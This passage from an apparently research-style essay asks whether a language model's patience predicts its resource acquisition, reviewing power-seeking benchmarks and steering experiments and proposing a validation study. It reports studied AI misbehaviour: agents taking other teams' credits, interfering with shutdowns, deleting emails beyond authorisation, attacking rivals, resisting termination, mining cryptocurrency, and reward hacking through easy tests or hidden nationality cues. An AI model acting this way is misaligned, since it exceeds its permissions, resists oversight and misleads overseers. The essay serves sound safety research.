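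Measurement error also matters more when the spread between models is narrow. Reliability is the variance of the models' true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only half a point, the same error reduces reliability to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

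Error in the patience score multiplies its observed correlation with acquisition by the square root of the score's reliability. If the true correlation were 0.3, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.27 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold would require about 107 models in the first case and 434 in the second. More models would be needed in practice, because this calculation assumes that acquisition is measured perfectly and that the true correlation stays at 0.3. The true correlation would probably fall too, since small differences in patience can cause only small differences in acquisition.

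Including older and smaller models would add variation in patience scores, but much of it would come from models that pick options by position or want less compensation for longer delays. Older and smaller models are also less capable, so adding them would strengthen the confounding that the capability view describes. It would be more useful to compare equally capable models that answer consistently but differ in patience, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview seem to in *EconEvals*, or to shift a single model's time preference with a steering vector.

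## What text games and agent sandboxes record as resource acquisition

On the patience-driven view, patience should matter most when acquiring a resource sets the agent back at first but helps it later, as in the permission example. A test that mostly counts other behaviour, such as shortcuts that solve a problem at once, could therefore show no link to patience even if the view is correct and patience is measured perfectly.

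### Power scores in adventure games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reproduce its definition of power, which is an agent's ability to influence the game world. Labels on each scene give amounts for four kinds of power: physical power, money, influence over other characters' wellbeing, and social influence. The score for a run adds up all four over every scene:

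power of a run = sum over scenes of (physical + money + wellbeing + social)

An agent's score is the average over several runs. Suppose two agents each play an invented game of four scenes at a royal court:

| Scene | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes a bribe (money 3) | studies medicine (0) |
| 2 | hires a guard (physical 1) | heals a soldier (wellbeing 1) |
| 3 | quarrels with the guard (0) | becomes a general's adviser (social 2) |
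| 4 | wins a bet (money 1) | takes command of the garrison (physical 2, social 2) |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The second agent gave up the bribe to learn a skill and gained more later, so the score can reflect the gains from investment. But if the game had ended after the third scene, the first agent would have led 4 to 3. The total also doesn't show what an agent has left at the end, because the bribe counts in full even if the agent spends it in the next scene.

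A high power score may also depend more on the game's story than on the agent. If the only way to finish a game is to win battles, every successful agent will gain physical power. Mujtaba and colleagues' results help to separate the two explanations. For each of ten games, they trained one agent to earn as many game points as possible and a second to do the same with a penalty for harmful or power-seeking actions. They scaled the power scores so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100.

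| Agent | Share of available points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 163.7 |
| Trained for points, with the penalty | 27.7% | 106.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small language model | 12.8% | 101.0 |

Training for points raised the power score by about 64, although nobody had rewarded power. The penalty removed 90% of that increase but only 11% of the extra points. Most of the increase in power was therefore unnecessary for the points these agents earned, so on average the story doesn't explain the increase. However, even the best agent earned less than a third of the available points, and playing the games well might require more power.

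Llama 2 7B's score is harder to interpret because the model barely beat random play on points. Its average amount of power could reflect restraint or just poor play. A stronger player might gain much more power, which would fit the correlation Ren and colleagues found between capability and power in these games.

More recent MACHIAVELLI scores are available, but they are used to measure deception rather than power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives results for eight current models, from 52.0 for GPT-5.5 to 66.1 for Mistral Large, where lower is better. The results come from the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, which uses MACHIAVELLI as a test of strategic deception. They are a poor substitute for power scores because power tended to move in the opposite direction to deception when Mujtaba and colleagues steered their agents towards or away from particular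 behaviours. This is probably because the games often offer a lie as a milder alternative to force.

### Ten tasks on one machine

Azarm and colleagues' *SysAdmin* benchmark counts only what an agent takes beyond the minimum for its task, which avoids the problem of a story that requires the agent to acquire resources. Seven models each worked through ten Linux administration tasks in a row, on the same machine and in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model went through this sequence ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In some conditions, the instructions included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, or a warning that somebody would review its work for shortcuts.

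An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged power-seeking in 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. The threat of termination didn't raise the rate, which was 1.00% with the threat alone and 2.00% with neither instruction. Human reviewers then rejected 11 of the 51 flags, leaving 40 cases, or 1.43%. They also checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, found no missed cases, and assumed there were none in the rest. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of those 2,749 tasks, about 27 more cases would raise the rate to 2.4%.

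Azarm and colleagues also explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain extra privileges and resist being stopped, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge can detect blatant power-seeking, but it is weak evidence that the judge would detect an agent quietly keeping a permission it doesn't need. They had also tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary administrator commands that are standard practice, so it doesn't flag some cases where an agent uses more access than it needs.

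The average score for resource acquisition, which covers hoarding, probing the network and collecting unneeded data, was 0.87%. This figure predates the human corrections and isn't a share of the 1.82%, since the average score for modifying the environment was already higher than that, at 2.38%. GPT-5 mini scored 3.7% on resource acquisition, which accounts for about three-fifths of the average, and no other model scored above 0.8%.

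GPT-5 mini was also the most patient of the 16 models in *EconEvals*. This is at most weak support for the patience-driven view, because it rests on one model and an uncorrected score. GPT-5 mini's corrected rate for power-seeking as a whole was 0.28%, the second lowest of the seven models.

*SysAdmin* could reveal patience because the agent stays on the same machine, so a tool or permission it acquires during the first task might save it work in the other nine. Azarm and colleagues suspect that the runs are still too short for agents to benefit from building up control. In the permission example, a patient agent needed only 11 later steps to benefit, so length may matter less than whether what an agent acquires in one task helps with the next. The tasks range from configuring a git server to compiling a database program, and a permission that helps with one may be useless for another.

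When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 often finished its current task, checked its pass rate, and went back to repair earlier failures if the rate was below 70%. Azarm and colleagues classify this as self-preservation. It is the clearest case of an agent working for its own future, but it involved no new resources.

### Useful and useless shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues rely less on a judge's opinion, because a program checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent used a particular shortcut. They tested ten models on seven tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times, for 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of those 86 runs (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

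Only some of the shortcuts involve acquiring resources. An agent can move credits from another team, or submit a computing job from an account with more privileges than its own. In other tasks it can override a maintenance freeze or interfere with a scheduled shutdown, which gives it control but no new resource to spend. The 5.1% rate therefore includes shortcuts that acquire no resources.

Agents took shortcuts far more often when they had no other way to finish. They did so in 4 of 210 runs of the ordinary tasks and in 37 of 210 runs where the experimenters had blocked the official route, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In 74 of the 83 cases where a later audit confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task, the traces show that the agent had tried the official route first.

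Two of the eight versions test whether the shortcut's usefulness matters. Both allow it, but it helps complete the task in only one. The reported differences imply that agents took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in one run when it wasn't, so they don't seem to take shortcuts merely because they come across them. The total of 86 includes these 18 runs, so not every case broke a rule.

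The comparison supports one step of the patience-driven argument, that agents acquire things because they are useful. But the shortcut was useful immediately, and the argument also assumes that agents care about what will be useful later. One of the seven tasks comes close to testing this assumption. An agent resolving customer support tickets can leave hidden notes for its future sessions, which takes effort now and helps the next day. This task and the three others with low rates together produced only 13 cases in 960 runs. That could mean that agents care little about future sessions. But the agents could also prepare for the next day through an approved handoff queue, so even a very patient agent had no need to hide anything.

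How much an agent takes may be more informative than how often it takes something. In one run with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after scaling down its services, and it transferred exactly 500 from another team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. An agent stockpiling credits would have had a reason to take more than 500, but a score that only records whether a transfer took place would treat it the same as GLM-5.1.

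### Saving energy and exceeding permission

Hoarding is easier to see in a survival simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and it dies when it runs out. The prompt describes the environment and the available actions but gives no goal.

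In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini could collect plentiful energy and spend 150 units to reproduce. Most reproduced soon after reaching 150, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. This looks like saving, although an agent that hadn't considered reproducing would also accumulate energy. All the agents were copies of the same model with the same starting prompt, so the model's patience score couldn't explain why some agents built up larger reserves than others. Masumori and Ikegami used only one model in this experiment because the growing population made the simulation expensive.

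In a second experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. Either could kill the other and take its energy. An agent that stays still can live for 20 steps on its own supply, so the other agent's 20 units would mainly help after that. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 20 extra steps of life that start 20 steps from now are worth 82% as much as 20 steps that start immediately, but with a factor of 0.9 they are worth only 12%. So if agents value survival, the more patient ones have more to gain from attacking.

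Of the eight models tested, all now old, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, the two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%, and the other five never attacked. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, so each condition probably had six trials. If so, a difference at least as large as five attacks against one would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so even this large drop is uncertain.

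*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger benchmark, which tests whether agents stay within their permissions. The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent deletes some. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something it was not authorised to do. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations.

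These results give little support to the capability view. Across the 24 configurations, the rate of unauthorised actions was unrelated to the rate of completed tasks, and it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). However, three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so the comparison covers a narrow range of ability.

Taking an unauthorised action is also different from acquiring a permission. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible to see whether agents would hold back. The agent that deletes emails already has access to the mailbox, and it gains nothing it could use later. The benchmark records how agents use the access they have, while the patience-driven view is about whether they collect more. Each run was also limited to five minutes.

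### Too few cases to rank the models

Models that acquire few resources in the sandboxes may still be able to acquire more, because the sandboxes measure propensity rather than capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes capability tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at obtaining compute and money than at the later stages of self-replication.

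Rare events leave little variation for a patience score to predict. In the ordinary version of *Instrumental Choices*, the ten models took four shortcuts in total, so at least six tied at zero. Even over all eight versions, a model that took no shortcuts in 168 runs could have a true rate of nearly 2%.

*SysAdmin* has more runs per model, but chance still accounts for much of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a corrected power-seeking rate of 5.56%, about 22 of the 40 confirmed cases. It often guessed what later tasks involved from their names and started on them, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its cases to hallucination. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models' rates range from 0 to 1.54%, with a variance of about 0.30 (in squared percentage points). With 400 tasks per model, chance alone would produce about 0.18. The reliability of these rates is therefore only about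 0.4, so a true correlation of 0.3 with patience would appear as about 0.19, even if patience were measured perfectly. This estimate is rough because there are only six models, but any study with similar rates would have the same problem.

More common behaviours vary more between models, but they are less closely related to acquiring resources. Azarm and colleagues also sent agents a security alert with a valid code, ordering them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the order about 70% of the time, GPT-5.2 34% and Grok 4 30%, while the other four models refused it less than 3% of the time. These differences would be much easier to correlate with patience. But the reason given for refusing was mostly that the message might be fake, so the refusals may reflect doubt about the alert more than a tendency to keep control.

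Researchers could also make acquisition more common by putting agents under pressure, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did by blocking the official route. That produces more cases to analyse, but the result then depends heavily on how a model reacts to being blocked, and patient and impatient models might react the same way.

Resource acquisition can still matter outside the laboratory even when it is rare. The Future of Life Institute describes an incident in which Alibaba's ROME agent, during a training run and without being told to, opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Because money is useful later, this is closer than most of the sandbox shortcuts to the kind of acquisition that patience should increase. But a single incident can't show whether patient models are more likely to do this.

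### Shortcuts that pay off at once

The timing of the reward is a separate problem that more runs wouldn't solve. Moving another team's credits fixes a budget shortfall within the same task, so it may even suit an impatient agent better than waiting for an extension. Consulting the user also takes time. Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 14.0% of the runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. They didn't measure patience, but reluctance to wait for an answer could partly explain the difference.

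There is also a hint of a negative relation in the few models that can be loosely matched across studies. Two Gemini 3 models took most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, and a related model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was one of the least patient in *EconEvals*. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, earlier relatives of the two models that took no shortcuts, were more patient, with implied interest rates less than half as high. The studies tested different versions of models from three developers, and differences in safety training could easily explain the pattern. Even if the pattern held in a larger sample, it wouldn't refute the patience-driven view, because agents in most of these tests have few chances to invest in a later benefit.

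## Whether changing a model's patience changes what it acquires

Comparing models can't settle whether patience causes acquisition, because models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview also differ in ability and safety training. A better test would make one model more patient, change nothing else and give it the same sandbox task again. If patience drives acquisition, the model should then acquire more. If patience about money doesn't carry over to what the model does as an agent, only its answers about money would change. If capability drives acquisition, the amount it acquires should change only when it also becomes better or worse at the task.

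Researchers can already change how a language model answers questions about time, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures what the altered model acquires. The closest evidence on acquisition comes from small game-playing agents and from language models that researchers had given values other than patience.

### Building a steering vector for time preference

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates long-term from short-term answers. They showed Qwen3-32B 400 questions, each followed once by a short-term answer and once by a long-term one. For a question about drawing up a roadmap, one answer concerned what the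 team could deliver in 30 days and the other where it wanted to be in ten years. At each layer they then calculated

steering vector = mean activation for long-term answers − mean activation for short-term answers

They scaled this vector to a length of 1 and added it at a single layer while the model wrote its reply:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

Here α is the strength of the steering, and a positive value pushes the model towards long-term answers while a negative value pushes it towards short-term ones. The model's weights stay the same, so researchers can compare the same model with and without steering. Rimsky and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with Llama 2 models, and a preference for short-term rewards was one of the behaviours they steered.

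In June 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported steering a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with a vector built from answers that contained no explicit time words. At the best setting, the odds of the long-term answer relative to the other answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. If those were the only two possible answers, the probability of the long-term one would rise from about 54% to 80%.

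Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave the model 13 open-ended questions. When asked what a team with a major organisational challenge should focus on, the unsteered model recommended clear communication and trust. With long-term steering it wrote about resilience and shared purpose, and with short-term steering it stressed immediate communication and knowing the deadline. Other answers shifted similarly between immediate fixes and strategy. The text became incoherent at a steering strength of 60, so they stopped the main tests at 50. They did not measure resource acquisition, and they leave agents to future work.

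Without a stated deadline, this model chose the ten-year sum over the six-month one 96% of the time. That leaves little room to make it more patient on such questions, so researchers might learn more by making it less patient and checking whether it acquires fewer resources.

### How far steering moves the money test

Mráz and Shenk also tested their vector on choices about money, which they hadn't used to build it. The prompt asked whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. These are the results at layer 40, averaged over all the delays:

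| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate sum | Choices of the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Random vectors of the same length had smaller effects, which didn't consistently reverse when α changed sign. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't by itself explain the result.

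The effect was largest at long delays. With strong short-term steering, the model chose money now over even 100 times as much in ten years, which implies a discount rate, k, of at least 0.027 per day. With strong long-term steering, it would wait for less than about 1.8 times as much, which implies a k of roughly 0.0002 or lower. These rates differ more than a hundredfold within one model, whereas the highest interest rate in *EconEvals* was only three times the lowest. Steering could therefore get around the problem that current models differ too little in patience.

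Steering a model's patience doesn't solve the problem of short tasks, because even at a discount rate (k) of 0.027 per day, a reward due in an hour loses only about 0.1% of its value. If steering changed what an agent acquired within an hour, it would have to be changing something besides the daily discount rate.

Changing a model's patience also changes its competence. Mráz and Shenk ran the steered model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 180 requests for complete travel itineraries, and counted how many commonsense checks the itineraries passed. Moderate long-term steering improved the score and short-term steering lowered it, which fits the link between patience and planning in the capability view. Very strong long-term steering also lowered the score, probably because the text began to lose coherence. A strength between moderate and very strong may make the model more patient while matching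 its unsteered score. That strength would suit an acquisition test, although an equal score could still hide better planning offset by clumsier writing.

### What else the vector may carry

Mráz and Shenk warn that their long-term and short-term answers also differ in urgency, abstraction and strategic scope. For example, one question asks for the first priority when a system fails. The short-term answer is to contain the damage, and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture so that the failure doesn't happen again. An agent that redesigns a server will probably need more permissions than one that restarts it, so it could acquire more because it has chosen a bigger job, even if it gives later rewards no extra weight.

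Statisticians would call the vector an instrument, meaning something that changes patience from outside. The usual estimate is

effect of patience = change in acquisition / change in patience

Suppose steering halves k, and the agent then takes spare permissions in 6 percentage points more of its runs. Halving k explains the whole increase only if the vector affects acquisition through patience alone. If 4 of the 6 points came from choosing bigger jobs, halving k would account for only 2. Random vectors can't reveal this error, because they don't push the model towards bigger jobs. Researchers would need a comparison vector for urgency or abstraction that leaves answers about money unchanged.

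Steering with the vector might also affect how well an agent keeps track of its own mistakes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the layers involved in time preference also carry information about whether earlier steps in a chain of reasoning contained errors. The directions for time preference and for errors are perpendicular, so they expect steering one not to affect the other. However, their classifier for time preference also predicted errors somewhat better than chance at several of these layers, which suggests some overlap. They haven't tested whether steering makes the model worse at noticing errors.

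A result of no change would also be hard to interpret. The steered models wrote a few words about money or at most 90 tokens of advice, while an agent may write thousands of tokens and must get its commands exactly right. A small loss of coherence from steering could reduce acquisition and cancel out an effect of patience.

Giving the model a persona would be a worse way to change its patience, because a model playing a child in the marshmallow test also takes on many of a child's other traits.

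### Game-playing agents with different discount factors

Experimenters can set γ directly when they train an agent from scratch. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), where small neural networks learned to play a game called Gathering. Two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival for a set time. The hits earn no points, but they let the agent collect apples undisturbed.

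Agents used the beam more when they discounted the future less. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, as it does when an agent buys a permission. When apples were very plentiful, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack, because a single agent couldn't have collected the extra apples. These results are the most direct experimental support for the patience-driven view, because agents made more effort to control a resource when the researchers raised γ.

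The published comparison covers beam use but not apples collected, and patience could increase the first while reducing the second. In most of the settings that posed a real dilemma, two aggressive agents each did worse than two peaceful ones. Two patient agents might therefore spend so much time removing each other that they finish with fewer apples than two impatient ones. Counting only final holdings would then make patience appear to reduce acquisition, even though it had increased attempts to acquire.

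Larger, more capable networks also attacked more in the same game, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples. The experimenters set γ and network size separately, so they could see that each one mattered. Researchers can't vary patience and capability separately as easily in finished language models.

### Shortening the horizon in training

The best evidence from training language models concerns exploits rather than resources. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with the rewards that follow it, with training that credits each action only with its own reward. The second method is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. An overseer can make up for the missing foresight by adding a reward for actions that look useful for later. In the main language-model experiments,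 both methods received the same feedback, so the difference in results comes from the training horizon.

Three exploits that took more than one step appeared under ordinary training but not under the short-sighted method:

- A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor code could pass.
- The same kind of model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them using only the summary. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.
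- In a grid world, a simple agent was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera first and score twice.

Blocking the camera is the closest of these to acquisition, because it gives the agent control over when the episode ends. Suppose an agent can either score once at step 6 by pushing in one box, or block the camera first and score at steps 16 and 20. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, blocking is better when γ¹⁶ + γ²⁰ is greater than γ⁶, which requires a γ above about 0.94. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the agent considered, rather than γ, and found that blocking became more likely as that number rose. When the overseer's guidance was noisy, agents with very short horizons often failed to push in a box at all, so some of their apparent restraint may be incompetence.

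Farquhar and colleagues didn't test their language models' patience before and after training, so k could have stayed the same while the exploits disappeared. A discount factor used in training determines which actions the training reinforces, but the finished model doesn't have to value the future at that rate. Language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that agents trained short-sightedly can also act over long periods.

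One of their own experiments shows how this can happen. They kept the short-sighted training for the loan task, but based the overseer's reward on the decision a second, fixed model made from the summary. The reward now carried information about what happened next, and the hidden use of nationality came back.

A model's existing habits also affect how it behaves after training. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. Under ordinary training, the model still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

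### Changing values in a community of agents

The simulated community in *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful template for the missing experiment with language models. In the main experiment, 25 agents running on GPT-4o each start with enough resources for about a week. Every day they can work in a factory, explore, give resources away or attack one another. A successful attack removes the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker, and richer agents are more likely to succeed. An agent can also spend resources to create a new resident, which sets up a long-term income link between the two. Unlike most of the sandboxes, this environment offers real investments.

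The researchers used prompts to make the agents either embrace or reject one of ten basic human values, such as security, tradition or power. They used questionnaires to check that the prompts worked. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's score for power rose from 3.2 to 6.0 when it was prompted to embrace power and fell to 1.1 when it was prompted to reject it. GPT-5 then read the records of each simulation and counted instances of seven kinds of behaviour, including power-seeking. Emphasising power increased power-seeking and betrayal more than emphasising any other value did.

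That is hardly surprising, since the prompt told agents to value control over resources and people. None of the 20 prompts is about the long term. The closest is the prompt against hedonism, which calls for discipline and self-restraint, but an agent can give up a pleasure now without expecting anything better later.

The questionnaires also show that it is hard to change one value alone. Psychologists know which of the ten values tend to go together in people and which conflict. When the prompts changed one value in GPT-4o, only about 47% of the related values moved in the expected direction, roughly the rate expected by chance. A prompt in favour of patience might likewise make an agent more cautious or obedient, and either change could affect how many resources it acquires.

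An experiment on patience could keep the community and the questionnaires, but it would need to measure how much each agent owns, which the simulation already tracks, instead of the acts of power-seeking that GPT-5 counted. It would also be better to alter one agent at a time. Every agent in the main comparisons had the same value, so under that design a patient agent would face equally patient rivals, and its final holdings would depend on their behaviour as much as its own. A prompt about the long term would not need to mention resources, so any increase in acquisition would be more informative than the increase in power-seeking was. The researchers would have to confirm that the prompt had lowered k, because most models in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* kept discounting steeply when told to think of the future.

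## The validation study that would decide between the three views

Steering a single model could show whether patience affects acquisition, but anyone choosing between agents also needs to know whether patience scores predict which models acquire more. One study could answer both questions. Researchers would measure the patience of about 40 models, give each one sandbox tasks that offer resources yielding benefits at different times, and then repeat the tasks with a few models steered to be more or less patient.

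*Instrumental Choices* already provides much of the design. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating all 1,680 runs would cost about 300 dollars, or 18 cents per run. But none of their eight versions varies how soon the shortcut brings its benefit, which should matter most to a patient agent.

### Measuring patience in three ways

Every model would answer a money questionnaire that covers a much wider range than Kirby's, with delays from an hour to five years and interest rates from 1% to several hundred per cent a year. The researchers would ask each question 20 times, reversing the order of the two options half the time, and would report separately any models whose answers depend mostly on that order.

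The models would also answer questions about giving up steps of their own work for later access. These questions use the sandbox's unit of time, but they still measure stated choices rather than actions in the sandbox.

Finally, each model would play a 60-turn farming game, in which it can sell a crop now or plant it for a bigger harvest between 1 and 40 turns later. The choice model in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* can estimate the discount factor, γ, separately from the chance that the agent looks only one step ahead. Abels and colleagues' sampling plan is also worth copying. They ran 100 scenarios ten times each to see how much an agent's choices vary, and another 400 once each to cover more situations.

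However, their starting assumption about γ would have to change. Its average of 0.8 does little harm in games of at most five rounds. But with a γ of 0.8, a reward 20 turns away keeps about 1% of its value, so a 60-turn game needs a starting assumption much closer to 1.

The farming game shouldn't be too similar to the sandbox. If both involved gaining access to a spare machine, a correlation between them might only show that models behave the same way in similar tasks. The researchers should also run every patience test in a separate conversation, with the same instructions and reasoning effort that the model will have as an agent. Azarm and colleagues left each model at its provider's default reasoning level, which differs between providers. Repeating all three tests on another day would show how reliable the scores are.

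### One resource in eight versions

In one possible environment, an agent cleans 10 customer records per step. It can use one step to set up access to a second machine, which will then clean 15 records by itself. In one version the machine cleans them immediately, and in the other it is busy and cleans them 20 steps later. In both versions, the agent gives up 10 records of its own work to gain 15.

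With exponential discounting, a benefit that arrives after t steps is worth 15 × γ^t records, and the agent should set up access when this is more than 10. An agent with γ = 0.95 will do so for delays of up to 7 steps, and an agent with γ = 0.99 for delays of up to 40. Both therefore set up access when the benefit is immediate, but only the more patient agent does so when the benefit is 20 steps away.

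The researchers would also vary whether the rules allow the agent to use the machine and whether the run lasts 60 steps or 15. A 15-step run ends before the delayed benefit arrives, so an agent that still sets up access isn't investing. It may be collecting things just because they are available, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with its coins.

The instructions should say that the team uses the records as they come in, but not how much an earlier record is worth. If they said that only the final total counts, an agent that discounted later records would be doing the task badly, and every competent model would act as if γ were 1.

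Small changes to the rules can also have large effects. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested two Gemini models on three tasks with the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. With an added reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, the models took it in 4 of 18. Every environment should therefore state its rule equally clearly, and the immediate and delayed versions should differ only in when the benefit arrives.

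Each agent should learn about the machine at the same step. A persistent agent comes across more opportunities, so a simple count of what it acquires would partly measure how long it keeps going. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which had no confirmed cases of power-seeking, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

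With 20 such environments, eight versions of each and ten repeats, each model would complete 1,600 runs. Testing 40 models would cost about $11,000 at the price per run in *Instrumental Choices*, though longer runs would cost more.

### Why timing is the decisive comparison

Suppose one group of models takes the machine in half of its runs and another group takes it in a fifth, whether the benefit is immediate or delayed. If the first group is also more patient, patience will correlate with acquisition. But the gap is 30 percentage points in both versions, so something other than patience probably explains it, such as a general readiness to try whatever is available. If patience drives acquisition, the gap should be close to zero when the benefit is immediate and larger when it is delayed.

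Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of patience depends on the delay. The researchers could estimate it with

log-odds of taking the resource = a + b × patience + c × delay + d × (patience × delay)

The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the chance of taking the resource divided by the chance of leaving it. Delay is 0 when the benefit is immediate and 1 when it comes 20 steps later. The effect of patience on the log-odds is therefore b for an immediate benefit and b + d for a delayed one. If the patience-driven view is right, b should be near zero and d should be positive.

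Capability could produce the same pattern, because a weak model may not work out that a machine will be useful in 20 steps. The equation therefore also needs terms for capability and for capability × delay. Changing the sandbox documentation would also help separate the two explanations. In half of the repeats, it would state how many records the machine will clear and when. In the other half, the agent would have to work this out from the machine's schedule. Stating the benefit removes most of the planning but leaves the wait, so an effect of patience should remain, while an effect of planning depth should shrink.

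| Comparison | Patience drives acquisition | Answers don't carry over | Capability explains both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money questionnaire and immediate benefits | No relation | No relation | Patient models take more, but not among equally capable models |
| Money questionnaire and delayed benefits | Patient models take more | No relation | Patient models take more, but not among equally capable models |
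| Farming game and delayed benefits | Patient models take more | Patient models take more | Patient models take more, but not among models with equal capability and planning depth |
| Delayed benefit stated outright | Relation with the questionnaire remains | Still no relation with the questionnaire | Relation with the questionnaire shrinks |
| One model steered to be more patient | Takes more delayed benefits but no more immediate ones | Only its answers about money change | Takes more only if it also gets better at the task |

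The results might be mixed. If γ from the farming game predicts which models take the delayed benefits and k from the money questionnaire doesn't, the theory about patient agents would be right, and the no-carry-over view would be right about the questionnaire.

### How many models and runs

A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of models it needs is roughly

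n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Here r is the correlation between the two scores, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.

| Correlation between the scores | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

Noise in the acquisition score shrinks the observed correlation in the same way as noise in the patience score:

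observed r = true r × √(reliability of patience × reliability of acquisition)

If the patience score has a reliability of 0.6 and the resource measure 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.27, and the study will need about 100 models instead of the 29 needed with perfectly reliable measures. The easiest remedy is more repetition. Six times as many patience questions would raise the first reliability to 0.9, and four times as many runs would raise the second to 0.8. The true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.42, and the study would need about 42 models. Repetition reduces only random error, so it would not correct a consistent bias, such as a model always preferring the second option.

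Forbidden acquisition is harder to measure because it is rare. If a model breaks the rules in 5% of 168 runs, its measured rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. A reliability of 0.8 requires about 210 runs per model if the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and about 1,900 if the standard deviation is 1 point.

The interaction needs even more data because it depends on the difference between two rates for each model. Splitting the 168 runs equally between immediate and delayed benefits would double the standard error to about 3.4 points. The main test should therefore use permitted resources, which agents are likely to take much more often. With 200 runs of each kind and rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 5 points. If the true difference has a standard deviation of about 10 points across models, the reliability is 0.8, which would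 be good enough.

A finding of no correlation would support the no-carry-over view, but a moderate link would remain possible. If 42 models showed a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.30. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the two measures, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.36.

### Models from the same family

These calculations treat every model as a separate case, although models from one developer share training data, methods and often an earlier version. Suppose 40 models come from eight families of five, and family accounts for 70% of the variation in both patience and acquisition. The effective number of models is then

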